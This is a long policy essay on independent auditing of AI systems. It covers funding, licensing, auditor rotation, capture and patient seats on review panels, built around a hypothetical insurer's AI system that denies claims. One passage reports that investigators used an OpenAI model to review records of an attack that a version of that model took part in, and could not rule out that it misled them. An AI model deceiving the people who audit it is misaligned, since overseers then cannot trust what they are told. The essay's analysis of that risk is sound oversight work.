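Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, an idea that the AI company Anthropic has endorsed. The think tank's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. This would resemble Gujarat's central fund. Combining the functions makes some sense, because a body that pays auditors can easily stop paying bad ones, but it also concentrates power. If AI companies supplied most of the fund and had seats on its board, auditors would have to please one funder instead of several.

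New York has launched an AI testing programme in which companies neither choose nor pay the evaluators. It is based at Binghamton University and has more than 80 scientists and publicly supported computing power. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, a possible weakness is that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists may therefore see much less than evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill.

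The European Union has addressed access through law. In June 2026 it set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and a third of its members can ask the European Commission to demand documents from an AI developer, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This makes the experts less dependent on invitations from developers. However, the panel still has to persuade the Commission, and documents don't provide hands-on access to a model.

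### California's November recommendations

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations on powerful AI models, with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

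The agency recommends licensing the auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations", the term used in SB 813. The state could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or technical expertise. CalMatters reports that the state should also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire them. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. This would make it harder for a company to hide an unfavorable result.

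The recommendation closest to the Gujarat experiment, that the state assign auditors, is only something to "consider". Companies would apparently still pay the auditors, because another recommendation would add a surcharge to those fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. If the state did assign auditors, payment by the company would matter less, since the company couldn't hire a different auditor. It could still matter if the company negotiated the fee or could delay it, so the state should set the amount.

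The state's power to revoke a licence threatens auditors only if someone finds out that an audit was bad. In Gujarat, engineers checked the audits. For AI, a second team could repeat a random share of each auditor's tests. Judging by METR's investigation, which used $400,000 of computing, repeating a fifth of the tests would cost roughly $80,000 in computing alone. That would be a small expense for a large AI company but a significant one for a small auditor.

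Compulsion can also reduce cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to get support for deeper changes. A company that didn't choose its auditor may well answer questions more slowly and volunteer less. The Gujarat result suggests that more honest reporting can be worth these drawbacks, but an AI company can withhold a file more easily than a factory can hide its chimney.

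The recommendations aren't binding unless legislators enact them. They cover only catastrophic risk, so they wouldn't affect an audit of the insurer's denials. Some of the people behind them argue that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to assess other harms. That may be true of licensing, but finding physicians to judge cancer denials is a separate problem.

### A market of auditors?

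Some people think competition among auditors is worth keeping. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, one of California's four advisers, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve them. AI developers then choose among the licensed bodies. Fathom, a non-profit, has proposed a similar system in which developers who opt in get partial protection from liability.

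The case for licensing private auditors is that governments are slow and AI changes quickly. A private auditor who invents a faster or more revealing test can win clients with it, while an official who invents one may wait years for permission to use it. The state can judge auditors by outcomes and revoke the licences of those who fail, so it doesn't need to understand every method.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that auditors in such a market would compete on speed, price and leniency. His main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-certified rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more lenient one. An agency that refused would have lost business at once, while the penalty for inflated ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten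 its survival. He adds that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

Customers often correct this in other markets. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire could hurt them. Scholl doubts that AI's customers will be as demanding, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The same is true of the insurer's customers. An employer who buys its health plans may like the low premiums, while the patient who loses treatment seldom chose the plan.

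A market can support some honest auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the economists who ran the Gujarat experiment, studied the ordinary audit market there. Most auditors did poor work, but some did good work, and regulators imposed fewer costly penalties on the good auditors' clients. The better auditors also appeared to earn more, though that estimate was imprecise. A good reputation was therefore worth something, but not enough to stop most auditors from reporting false passes.

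Scholl accepts that assigning auditors at random would remove the incentive to be lenient, but points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This seems too pessimistic. The state could make auditors compete on accuracy by assigning more audits to firms whose findings are confirmed when someone repeats the work, much as Gujarat's auditors earned more in the second year for accurate readings. This approach requires results that someone can check, which is feasible for denied claims but much harder for an assurance that a model will never help anyone build a weapon.

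### When the auditor's tools come from the company it audits

METR's investigators had to review records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, which took six days instead of the planned two. They used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. According to TNW, a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

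Ordinary conflict-of-interest forms don't cover this dependence. An auditor with no financial tie to the company may still rely on the company's product to see the evidence. In the insurer's case, a tool that misses the same errors as the denial system is more likely than a model that deliberately deceives the auditor, though deception would be more alarming.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model of such failures from reliability engineering. Some errors come from a shared component and affect every system that contains it, while the rest occur independently. Suppose that 10% of the insurer's wrongful denials would fool any system built on a particular AI model, and that each such system also misses 10% of the others for reasons of its own. Then

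- each system misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%
- the denial system and an audit tool on the same model both miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10² = 10.9%
- two equally accurate systems with independent errors would both miss 0.19² = 3.6%

Adding more tools built on the same model barely helps, because the share that all of them miss never falls below 10%. Adding one tool whose errors are independent of theirs helps more than adding any number of tools built on that model.

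Such a tool is hard to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that systems with no component in common can still fail on the same hard cases, as leading models from different companies did in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Switching to a rival's model keeps the auditor from depending on the insurer's supplier, but the new model may still make the same mistakes as the insurer's. The auditor has to measure how often the two models make the same errors on files with trusted verdicts.

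Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. For control, an outside organisation paid by the audited company would get a middling grade, and an organisation with enforceable access that another party appoints and pays would get the highest. On this scale, the reading that METR delegated to GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score 0 for shared technology, and therefore 0 overall, however independent METR's staff are.

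Taking the lowest grade is severe, but it stops an auditor from making up for a compromised tool with clean finances. The scale is untested. In one calculation, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but that figure depends on values the two researchers chose, such as a 90% share of common errors for an auditor from the same model family.

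The insurer's auditor can limit the problem fairly cheaply, because a physician who rereads a file shares no software with the denial system. The auditor should state which AI models it used and for what, and have physicians reread a random sample of the files those models cleared. The physicians need to read the original records, because a summary written by the same model could leave out the line that shows the denial was wrong.

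## Does rotating reviewers reduce capture?

Some of the ties described in the last section grow stronger with time. An auditor who returns to the same insurer every year gets to know its managers and starts to rely on the fee it pays. One remedy is to replace the auditor every few years, as financial auditing has done for decades. How much this helps depends on what causes the capture.

### Capture without bribes

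George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) attributes regulation that favours an industry to material interest. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article.) An industry wants things that only the state can provide, such as barriers to new competitors, and gives political parties votes and resources in return. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and so competed with trains. The limit for trucks that served only one station was 14,000 pounds.

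Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators about capture. He believed the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the industry. If he was right, rotation alone achieves little, because each new commissioner faces the same rewards as the last. Stigler "overclaims", according to a retrospective in ProMarket, and regulators do sometimes act against an industry's wishes. But his point about rewards applies to the insurer's panel, because the insurer also pays each new reviewer.

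Reviewers can also be captured because they rely on the company for information. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, summarises Wendy Wagner's work on how interest groups swamp agencies with complex submissions that the agencies must by law consider. Even an agency acting in good faith may lack the means to check them. If only the insurer's engineers can explain what the denial system's records mean, the panel will probably accept their explanation. Rotation makes this worse, at least for a while, because a new panel has to ask them more questions.

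Kwak writes about "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook. He thinks regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they identify with, look up to or meet often. In 2010, staff setting up a new US consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there mistook an employee of the institution's long-standing regulator for a member of the agency's team, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

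Some studies support the idea that group membership and repeated contact influence people. In an experiment that Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In a study of supermarkets, cashiers' productivity depended on how productive the colleagues who could see them from behind were, but only if they often worked the same shifts. Neither study shows that such influences changed a regulator's decision, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) Kwak concedes that this is very hard to prove.

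Of these influences, rotation deals best with relationships, because a reviewer who leaves after two years has fewer chances to make friends at the insurer. It does less about identity and status, because her replacement may have trained at the same hospital and admire the same chief medical officer. Kwak quotes an employee of a US office that inspected offshore oil platforms, who said almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns. Replacing one of those inspectors with another would have changed very little. Kwak's suggested remedies include recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing internal devil's advocates, but not rotation.

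### Who has to leave?

"Rotation" can mean replacing one person or an entire firm, and the effects differ.

| Who changes | What this interrupts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | Her acquaintance with the insurer's staff | Her colleagues' ties and the panel's habits |
| The lead auditor | The leader's relationship with the insurer's managers | The firm's fee and most of the audit team |
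| The whole audit firm | The firm's hope of keeping the client indefinitely | Reliance on the insurer for information, which increases |
| The whole panel | Every member's acquaintance with the insurer, and habits the members share | The outlook of the profession they all come from |

For a large audit, replacing the lead auditor is the mildest of these forms of rotation. In US financial audits, the lead partner typically works about 293 hours on a client, roughly 4.5% of the total hours. The firm can keep everyone else in place, and it still has a financial incentive to retain the client for the next year.

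Even replacing the whole panel leaves the body that appoints it in place. An insurer that can't befriend reviewers may instead try to influence the officials who decide which physicians qualify for the pool, and those officials may stay in their jobs for twenty years.

### Five years in the United States

A US listed company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. But since the reforms that followed Enron, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave after five years and stay away for five more. Under the earlier rule, lead partners could stay for seven years and return after two.

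*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential records from the US accounting board on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. The records include 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them at the five-year limit.

Gipper and colleagues found that, on nearly every measure, audits did not get worse over a partner's five-year term. If familiarity made auditors lenient, quality should have declined. The measures included how often companies later had to correct their accounts, what inspectors found when they examined the audits, and the size of accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better. None of these three showed a clear trend, and the estimates for accruals were precise enough to detect even a small one.

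The exception was that companies announced corrections to their accounts more often in the first two years under a new partner. Yet the accounts that needed correcting were about equally common throughout a partner's term. Perhaps mistakes occur at a steady rate and are found when someone new looks at the books. Gipper and colleagues accept that this is consistent with a "fresh look" benefit, but the published version of their paper, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reports little support for such benefits overall.

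Rotation may still have an effect. Every partner in the data faced the five-year limit, so the study compares early years with late ones under rotation and can't show how a partner would behave in year 15. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline. Earlier findings are mixed, too. Of four studies of compulsory partner rotation cited in the paper, two found that audits improved, one found that they got worse and one found no change.

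In a new partner's first year after a rotation, the audit took more hours and the client paid a lower fee. Both effects reversed over the rest of the partner's term. Audit firms apparently put in the extra hours to make up for what the new partner didn't know.

When partners left early without an explanation such as retirement or promotion, their clients' accounts from the year before were more likely to need correcting later, and inspectors found more faults in their audits from that year. Firms seem to remove at least some partners because their work is poor. For the insurer's panel, this is a reason to replace a reviewer who fails on seeded files without waiting for her term to end. But the panel's organiser should publish the reason for any early departure, because otherwise the insurer could quietly push out a reviewer it found too strict.

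### Ten years in the European Union

The EU also requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after at most ten years, and member states can set a shorter limit, according to Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*. The partners in charge must leave the audit after seven years, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. legalblog.ie's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* adds that the ten-year limit can rise to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or 24 if at least two firms share the audit, and that a firm that leaves can't return for four years. CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, says the purpose is to address the "familiarity threat". A limit that can extend to two decades is weak protection against familiarity, though the firm does know that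 it won't keep the client forever.

The American data give a reason for caution about this approach. In the first year after 431 changes of audit firm, inspectors from the accounting board were more likely to find a fault in the audit, and the new auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls. Gipper and colleagues think that unfamiliarity with the client probably explains both results, although the new auditors could equally have reported more weaknesses because they looked at the controls afresh. These companies chose to change, some perhaps because they were in trouble, so the figures don't test the European rule. Still, they fit the rest of the study, in which replacing several senior people at once caused more disruption than replacing one.

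### Do inspectors go easy on places they know?

Evidence from inspections outside finance is more favourable to rotation. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that found auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. They also cite research on food safety, where frequent contact may make inspectors more expert but exposes them to social pressure and even bribery. Only a minority of the audit systems in their survey require rotation.

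The supplier audits are probably a better guide to the insurer than the American accounts. Investors, analysts and lawyers watch listed companies closely, and the accounting board inspects their auditors, so a partner who grew lenient would run a real risk of being caught. Few people outside the insurer see a denied claim, so nobody else is likely to catch a lenient reviewer. Familiarity can therefore do more damage there, and the case for limiting it is stronger.

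### How many reviewers does rotation take?

Suppose a state agency replaces the insurer's panel of three every two years and doesn't let anyone return for four years. The number of people it needs is

seats × (term + gap) / term = 3 × (2 + 4) / 2 = 9

Three panels serve in the first six years, and the first panel can return at the start of the seventh. If conflicts of interest exclude half of the qualified physicians, the agency needs 18 qualified physicians to fill the panels.

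Even 18 physicians may not be enough. If each independently has a 50% chance of a conflict, there is only a 59% chance that at least nine of the 18 will have none. The agency would need 26 physicians to raise that chance to 95%. Reserving the three seats for an oncologist, a rehabilitation physician and a psychiatrist makes it harder still. If the agency has six of each, the chance that at least three in every specialty are free of conflicts is 28%.

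All these people also have to qualify. At 50 hours for a 200-file exam, 18 candidates would spend 900 hours on the exam alone, even if they all passed the first time.

Rotation requires far fewer extra reviewers if insurers share a pool. Nine physicians could serve three insurers at once, with each group of three spending two years at one insurer and then moving to the next. Each group would return to its first insurer after four years away, and no extra physicians would be needed. Financial auditors can rotate in a similar way because they have many clients. The average partner in the American data led the audits of two listed companies and five other organisations. But a physician with a conflict at one insurer may well have one at the others, since many doctors treat patients from several insurers.

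Finding enough auditors is harder for AI developers. Only a few organisations can examine the most advanced models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists increasing the number of such organisations quickly, without losing quality, among the field's most urgent challenges. By the same formula, each developer needs three audit firms for two-year terms with a four-year gap, but only two under the EU's ten-year limit with the same gap. Cooling-off periods reduce the supply further because many of the people who understand these models have recently worked for the companies that build them. For now, it seems more realistic to rotate the people within each evaluation organisation than to rotate the organisations, though this does not reduce the organisation's dependence on the developer's goodwill.

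### Staggered terms and random draws

The agency could give each of the three reviewers a three-year term and replace one every year, rather than all three at once. With a four-year gap between terms, this takes 3 × (3 + 4) / 3 = 7 people instead of nine, and two of the three reviewers always have at least a year's experience.

The disadvantage is that each reviewer spends three years with the insurer instead of two, and the panel's habits can outlast all its original members. If the two remaining reviewers have become lenient, they will teach the newcomer to be lenient too. She should therefore calibrate on the reference set before she hears how her colleagues usually decide.

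Drawing new members by lot from the certified pool makes it harder for the insurer to influence who judges it, as random assignment did for the factories in Gujarat. It also stops the insurer from cultivating the next panel in advance, but only if the pool is big enough that the insurer can't predict who will be chosen. With exactly nine eligible people and two-year terms, every panel after the second is predictable, because six of the nine have served too recently to be chosen. With 18 people free of conflicts, 12 would be available at each change, each with a one-in-four chance of selection. If conflicts still excluded half of those who qualified, the agency would have to certify 36.

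An insurer could also interfere with the draw by creating conflicts of interest. It might invite a strict oncologist to give a well-paid lecture, which would disqualify her from its panel. The agency should forbid insurers to offer paid work to anyone in the pool, since a rule that only disqualifies the physician would let insurers remove reviewers they don't want.

### What the old panel knew

The main objection to rotation is that experienced reviewers take their knowledge with them. When US regulators were writing the five-year rule, large audit firms supported the aims of rotation but argued that knowledge of the client and team continuity could improve audits. Many asked for shorter gaps before partners could return. The firms had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the extra hours in a new partner's first year suggest that rotation does lose knowledge.

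Suppose the insurer's first panel takes a year to discover that the AI system overlooks treatments that doctors recorded only in free-text notes. If the members leave without telling anyone, the next panel may approve denials caused by this error for another year. The new panel will also depend on the insurer to explain the system, and rotation can't fix that kind of capture.

Some of this knowledge would have gone out of date anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems. If the insurer replaces its model, the old panel's list of typical errors may be wrong, and a reviewer who trusts it too much could miss new kinds of error. Knowledge of where the insurer keeps its records, or which answers from its staff need checking, should last longer.

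Overlapping terms are one way to pass on what the outgoing reviewer knows. At large clients, US audit firms appear to have the next lead partner "shadow" the current one. Partners together spend more hours on the audit in the outgoing lead partner's final year, and the new lead partner's hours don't jump the year after, whereas at smaller clients they do. The preparation reportedly begins up to two years before the change.

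For the insurer, even a short overlap can require more reviewers. If each two-year panel has to shadow its predecessor for six months, the agency needs 12 people instead of nine, because the first panel's members would still be in their four-year gap when the fourth panel had to start shadowing. Staggered terms provide an overlap without the extra people.

A handover file is cheaper. According to legalblog.ie, the EU requires outgoing auditors to give their successors a file with all relevant information. The insurer's panel could record the system's known errors with examples, the cases where the rubric was hard to apply, and any documents the insurer was slow to provide. The panel should write the file itself, because the insurer could leave out its own delays.

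New members can also absorb the old panel's outlook by reading its file. Before opening it, they should review a sample of old denials without seeing their predecessors' verdicts. If they find twice as many wrongful denials as the old panel did, either the old panel had become lenient or the new one is too strict, and outside physicians can decide which. Without a step like this, rotation exposes old mistakes only if someone happens to notice them.

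### Rotation in AI oversight

None of the AI laws and standards compared earlier requires auditors to rotate. In New York City, for example, an employer can hire the same auditor for its bias audit every year.

A state with enough insurers could test the idea. It could replace the members of a randomly chosen half of the panels after two years, leave the others in place for six, and have outside physicians reread a sample of files from both groups each year. The American accounting data can't provide this comparison because no partner was allowed to stay. If the long-serving panels became more lenient, the rereading should show that they cleared more wrongful denials, and the state could weigh that difference against the cost of the larger pool.

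## What do affected users add to a review panel?

None of the laws, standards or credentials compared earlier reserves a seat for affected users, the people an AI system makes decisions about. For the hypothetical insurer, those people are its patients, who never operate the denial system and may not know it exists. One argument for seating them rests on what they know, and another on what they stand to lose.

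Patients know about harms that don't appear in the file. A physician reading the record may see that the insurer refused a scan and offered physiotherapy instead. A patient who has tried to use that offer may know that the nearest clinic in the plan is 90 miles away and has a four-month waiting list. Affected people may also notice that an audit has left them out. According to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said at a workshop that advocates had asked why New York City's bias audits didn't cover disability. They were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

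Affected users have a stake in the decision, which is a reason to include them even if they have no special knowledge. When an insurer wrongly denies treatment, it saves money and the patient goes untreated, so patients have a reason to object when everyone else on the panel would rather let the denial pass. A lawyer for a patients' group could fill this role even if she has never been seriously ill, provided she sees the evidence and has some power to act on it.

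### A third party at the table

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) developed the argument from stakes, and their book *Responsive Regulation* took it up the following year. They start from a dilemma: regulators and companies cooperate best when they deal with each other repeatedly and have some discretion, but these conditions also encourage capture. The standard remedies, including rotation, make both capture and cooperation harder.

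Ayres and Braithwaite model the relationship between a regulator and a company as a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or cheat. A regulator who sympathises with the company is less tempted to punish it for minor faults it has admitted, which makes the company more willing to admit them. But such a regulator is also less inclined to retaliate when the company cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite were surprised to conclude from this that some capture is desirable. An insurer might tell a friendly panel about a software error that it would hide from a hostile one, but the same panel might overlook an error that the insurer had hidden.

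One solution is to give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a place in the negotiations and the standing to take legal action itself. A panel that reviews an insurer's denials could then stay on good terms with the insurer, but the insurer would have to win over a patients' group as well to hide a bad denial.

The insurer might capture that group too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's position contestable, so that rival groups can expose and replace it if it is captured. The threat can work even if nobody acts on it. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations could sit on only about 50 standard-setting committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, which signalled that it might join later. It also trusted the standards body to warn it when a committee needed a consumer representative,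 because the body knew the federation would probably find out anyway and cause trouble.

This answer depends on other groups being able to step in. Cancer patients have many organisations, but people with a rare metabolic disorder may have only one, with a part-time director. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical and call for others to find out where it holds. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* is also cautious about giving such groups more power in regulation, and concludes that stable collaboration requires, at a minimum, local issues, groups willing to cooperate and a way for mainstream beneficiaries to exclude fringe ones. The last condition is a problem for a panel meant to hear about harms the mainstream has missed.

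### What lay members do on ethics boards

American research ethics boards, known as institutional review boards, have included lay members for decades. Federal rules require at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and one who has no tie to the institution, and the same person can fill both roles.

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. The community members were seldom primary reviewers, who lead the discussion of an application, and they hesitated to take on that job. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. They played a much greater role in discussing applications they had not been assigned, and in those discussions they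 talked more than others about what the consent form told participants.

The lack of lead roles probably matters. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues found that primary reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to discussions at eight leading medical centres, while other members contributed little. Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might work just as well. Another option is to give the quieter members more to do.

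Lay members of research ethics boards give differing accounts of their experience. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed boards at the US National Institutes of Health and found that nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists saw checking the consent document as their main duty. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that the NIH nonscientists felt colleagues listened to them, while lay members at academic health centres felt ill prepared and not respected. Bruce Gordon, who chairs an ethics board in Nebraska, says in *Nurture input from community members* that such members "tend to get shunted" into tasks like the consent form.

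These findings give some support to the argument from knowledge, since lay members did raise different points. Lidz and colleagues gave confidentiality as an example, but thought that the members offered a nonscientific view more than their community's view. Likewise, a patient on the insurer's panel might notice that a denial letter is incomprehensible but be unable to speak for other patients. The studies provide less evidence about the argument from stakes, because a person who lives near a hospital may have nothing to lose from its research.

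### Patients and consumers on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer comparison because its advisory committees vote on particular products. By law, a drug committee includes a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives.

Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) cites an analysis in which the FDA's action agreed with the committee's recommendation 262 times out of 298, or 88%. The committee and the FDA had much the same data, so this doesn't show how often the vote changed the FDA's decision, and it shows even less about the effect of one patient's vote.

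In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Zuckerman (2006) examined 866 votes by members of 11 drug and device committees between 1998 and 2005. Consumer members' voting patterns did not differ from those of clinical and scientific members, but there was little room for a difference because the committees were unanimous on 66% of the drugs and 75% of the devices they recommended. Members also described pressure to conform, and some voted for products after strongly criticising their safety or the evidence for them. A consumer member who voted with everyone else may therefore have agreed or may have given in to pressure.

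More recent votes seem to have been closer. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, cite research in which at least 60% of votes were not unanimous. They suggest that patient and consumer representatives could decide close votes, but did not test whether they did.

The best figures on speaking time concern experts. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words that voting members spoke at 49 meetings, an average of about 1,250 each. Experts who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians, such as engineers and bioethicists, spoke about 213 fewer words than physicians, after adjustment for sex. Yet their odds of voting against approval were more than twice as high. Quiet members can evidently disagree,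 so a panel that judges opinion by who speaks up will miss some dissent.

The same study suggests that letting patients speak is a poor substitute for giving them seats on the panel. Voting members questioned members of the public at only 10 of the 49 meetings, and patients at only two.

### Do AI auditors involve users?

Many AI auditors think affected people should be involved in audits, but few have shown that they involve them. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing, including 56 who had taken part in an audit. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving those most at risk of harm, 19 (41%) called it critical. Only two linked to documents that showed such involvement.

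Secrecy partly explains the gap. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation, and several others cited confidentiality agreements. Some auditors who consult users may therefore be unable to prove it. But 35% of those asked said they lacked the access they needed to the system's current or future users, so many could not easily have consulted them.

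Consultation can also change little. An internal auditor at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about workshops that led to a couple of product tweaks but never to a change in the model or its data. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said at the National Academies workshop that even when frontline workers and community members take part, they rarely get a say in how to measure whether the AI works. On the insurer's panel, that would mean asking patients to apply a rubric after the physicians had decided what counts as wrongful.

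Users have found faults without being asked. After people noticed bias in the way Twitter's software cropped photographs, the company published the code and offered cash prizes in 2021 to anyone who could demonstrate further harms. In Rastogi and colleagues' image study, described earlier, diverse raters reported bias problems that trained raters had missed. But while anyone on Twitter could compare two cropped photographs, a patient sees only her own denial and would need access to many files to tell a pattern from bad luck.

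The survey is several years old, and most responses came from the US and Europe. Costanza-Chock and colleagues focused on professional auditing and did not systematically include people who run community-led audits, so their figures can't show how well community-led audits work. Direct evidence on patients who judge individual AI decisions alongside experts is even scarcer, so ethics boards and drug committees are the main guides.

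### When would two patients change the result?

Suppose the insurer's panel has five physicians and two patients, and needs a majority of four votes to find a denial wrongful. The table shows what happens when both patients vote "wrongful".

| Physicians who say "wrongful" | Physicians' own verdict | Full vote | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | Justified | 2–5 | Justified |
| 1 of 5 | Justified | 3–4 | Justified |
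| 2 of 5 | Justified | 4–3 | Wrongful |
| 3 of 5 | Wrongful | 5–2 | Wrongful |

The two patients change the verdict only when they vote the same way and the five physicians split three to two against them. If the patients disagree with each other, their votes cancel out.

In an earlier example, five reviewers agreed on 176 of 200 denials and split on the other 24. If 10 of those splits were three to two, the patients could change at most 10 verdicts, or 5% of the total. Their votes offer some protection against capture, because an insurer that had won over three physicians would no longer have a guaranteed majority. But if it had won over four, the patients could not outvote them.

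Giving patients votes is even less useful if the reason for including them is what they know. If patients know about a harm that experts miss, the experts will probably all miss it and outvote the patients five to two. The ten unlawful denials that the panel's rubric omitted would all be among the 148 that the physicians unanimously cleared.

Those files could get a second review if the two patients had the power to order one. The patients could jointly send up to 20 cleared denials to a physician and a coverage lawyer who have not seen the rubric or the first verdicts. If each reviewer spent 15 minutes per file, this would take 10 hours of their combined time. Even if the patients picked 20 of the 148 files at random, they would have a 78% chance of including at least one of the ten unlawful denials. Patients who had fought the same kind of denial should do better than random selection.

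The insurer's auditor could test whether the patients know which files to reopen. It would mix the 20 files the patients chose with 20 drawn at random from the other cleared files, without telling the second reviewers which were which. If the reviewers overturned eight of the patients' choices and two of the random ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the patients' favour only about 3% of the time. If the two rates stayed close over several audits, the patients would be adding little knowledge about which files to reopen, though they might still deter the insurer from pressuring the physicians.

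The second reviewers would keep the final say, so patients could not force the insurer to pay for treatment the policy excludes. This also limits the protection against capture, because an insurer that appoints the second reviewers can influence both rounds. So whoever assigns the panel should also assign the second reviewers. Patients should be able to publish a short dissent when a second review goes against them, without identifying the person in the file.

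### Token seats and divided loyalties

The ethics boards show that a seat can become merely symbolic. A single patient among physicians is easy to ignore and, judging by the drug committees, may feel pressure to agree. Adding a second patient helps. The panel could also have everyone record a verdict before discussion, make patients lead reviewers for some files, and require a written reply to any question patients raise. Training would also help, and lay members want it, according to Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*.

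Users can also have conflicts of interest. Kanter and Mankowitz studied 234 drug committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. These figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed an organisation had no drug company funding when they couldn't identify its donors. They did not establish whether the ties affected anyone's vote.

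These conflicts can be hard to see. At the meeting, representatives often did not disclose their role in the organisation, and no rule requires the FDA to tell the public who funds the organisation. The agency's disclosure form covers such ties under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form.

A patient's interests don't always oppose the company's. People with a serious disease often want a drug approved as much as its manufacturer does. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* describes an approval that many people thought patient advocacy had heavily influenced, and that raised concerns about patients' long-term health. On the insurer's panel, the patient's interests normally conflict with those of the company under audit, so the argument from stakes is stronger there. But a member whose charity takes money from a cancer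 drug's manufacturer has a second reason to find that the insurer was wrong to refuse the drug. She should declare the charity's donors and step aside from those files, as a physician would. Anyone with a claim pending before the insurer should do the same, since the insurer could reward or punish her.

### Who gets the seat, and on what terms?

Volunteers may be unlike the patients they are supposed to speak for. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* reports on 1,481 statements by members of the public who chose to speak at drug committee meetings. Speakers supported approval in 82% of the statements, and 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest. The FDA also appoints consumer representatives, but public interest groups complain that many of their seats are vacant or go to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups,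 according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*.

Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two ways to choose a group fairly. Political parties could tell voters which groups they would choose, or each citizen could give a voucher to a group, with the seats going to the groups that receive the most. Both seem too elaborate for one insurer. A state agency could instead draw names by lot from people whose requests the insurer had denied and invite them to apply. The draw should include people who never appealed, because those who appeal may be healthier, richer or more persistent. Two people can't represent every patient, so the panel shouldn't present their verdicts as public opinion.

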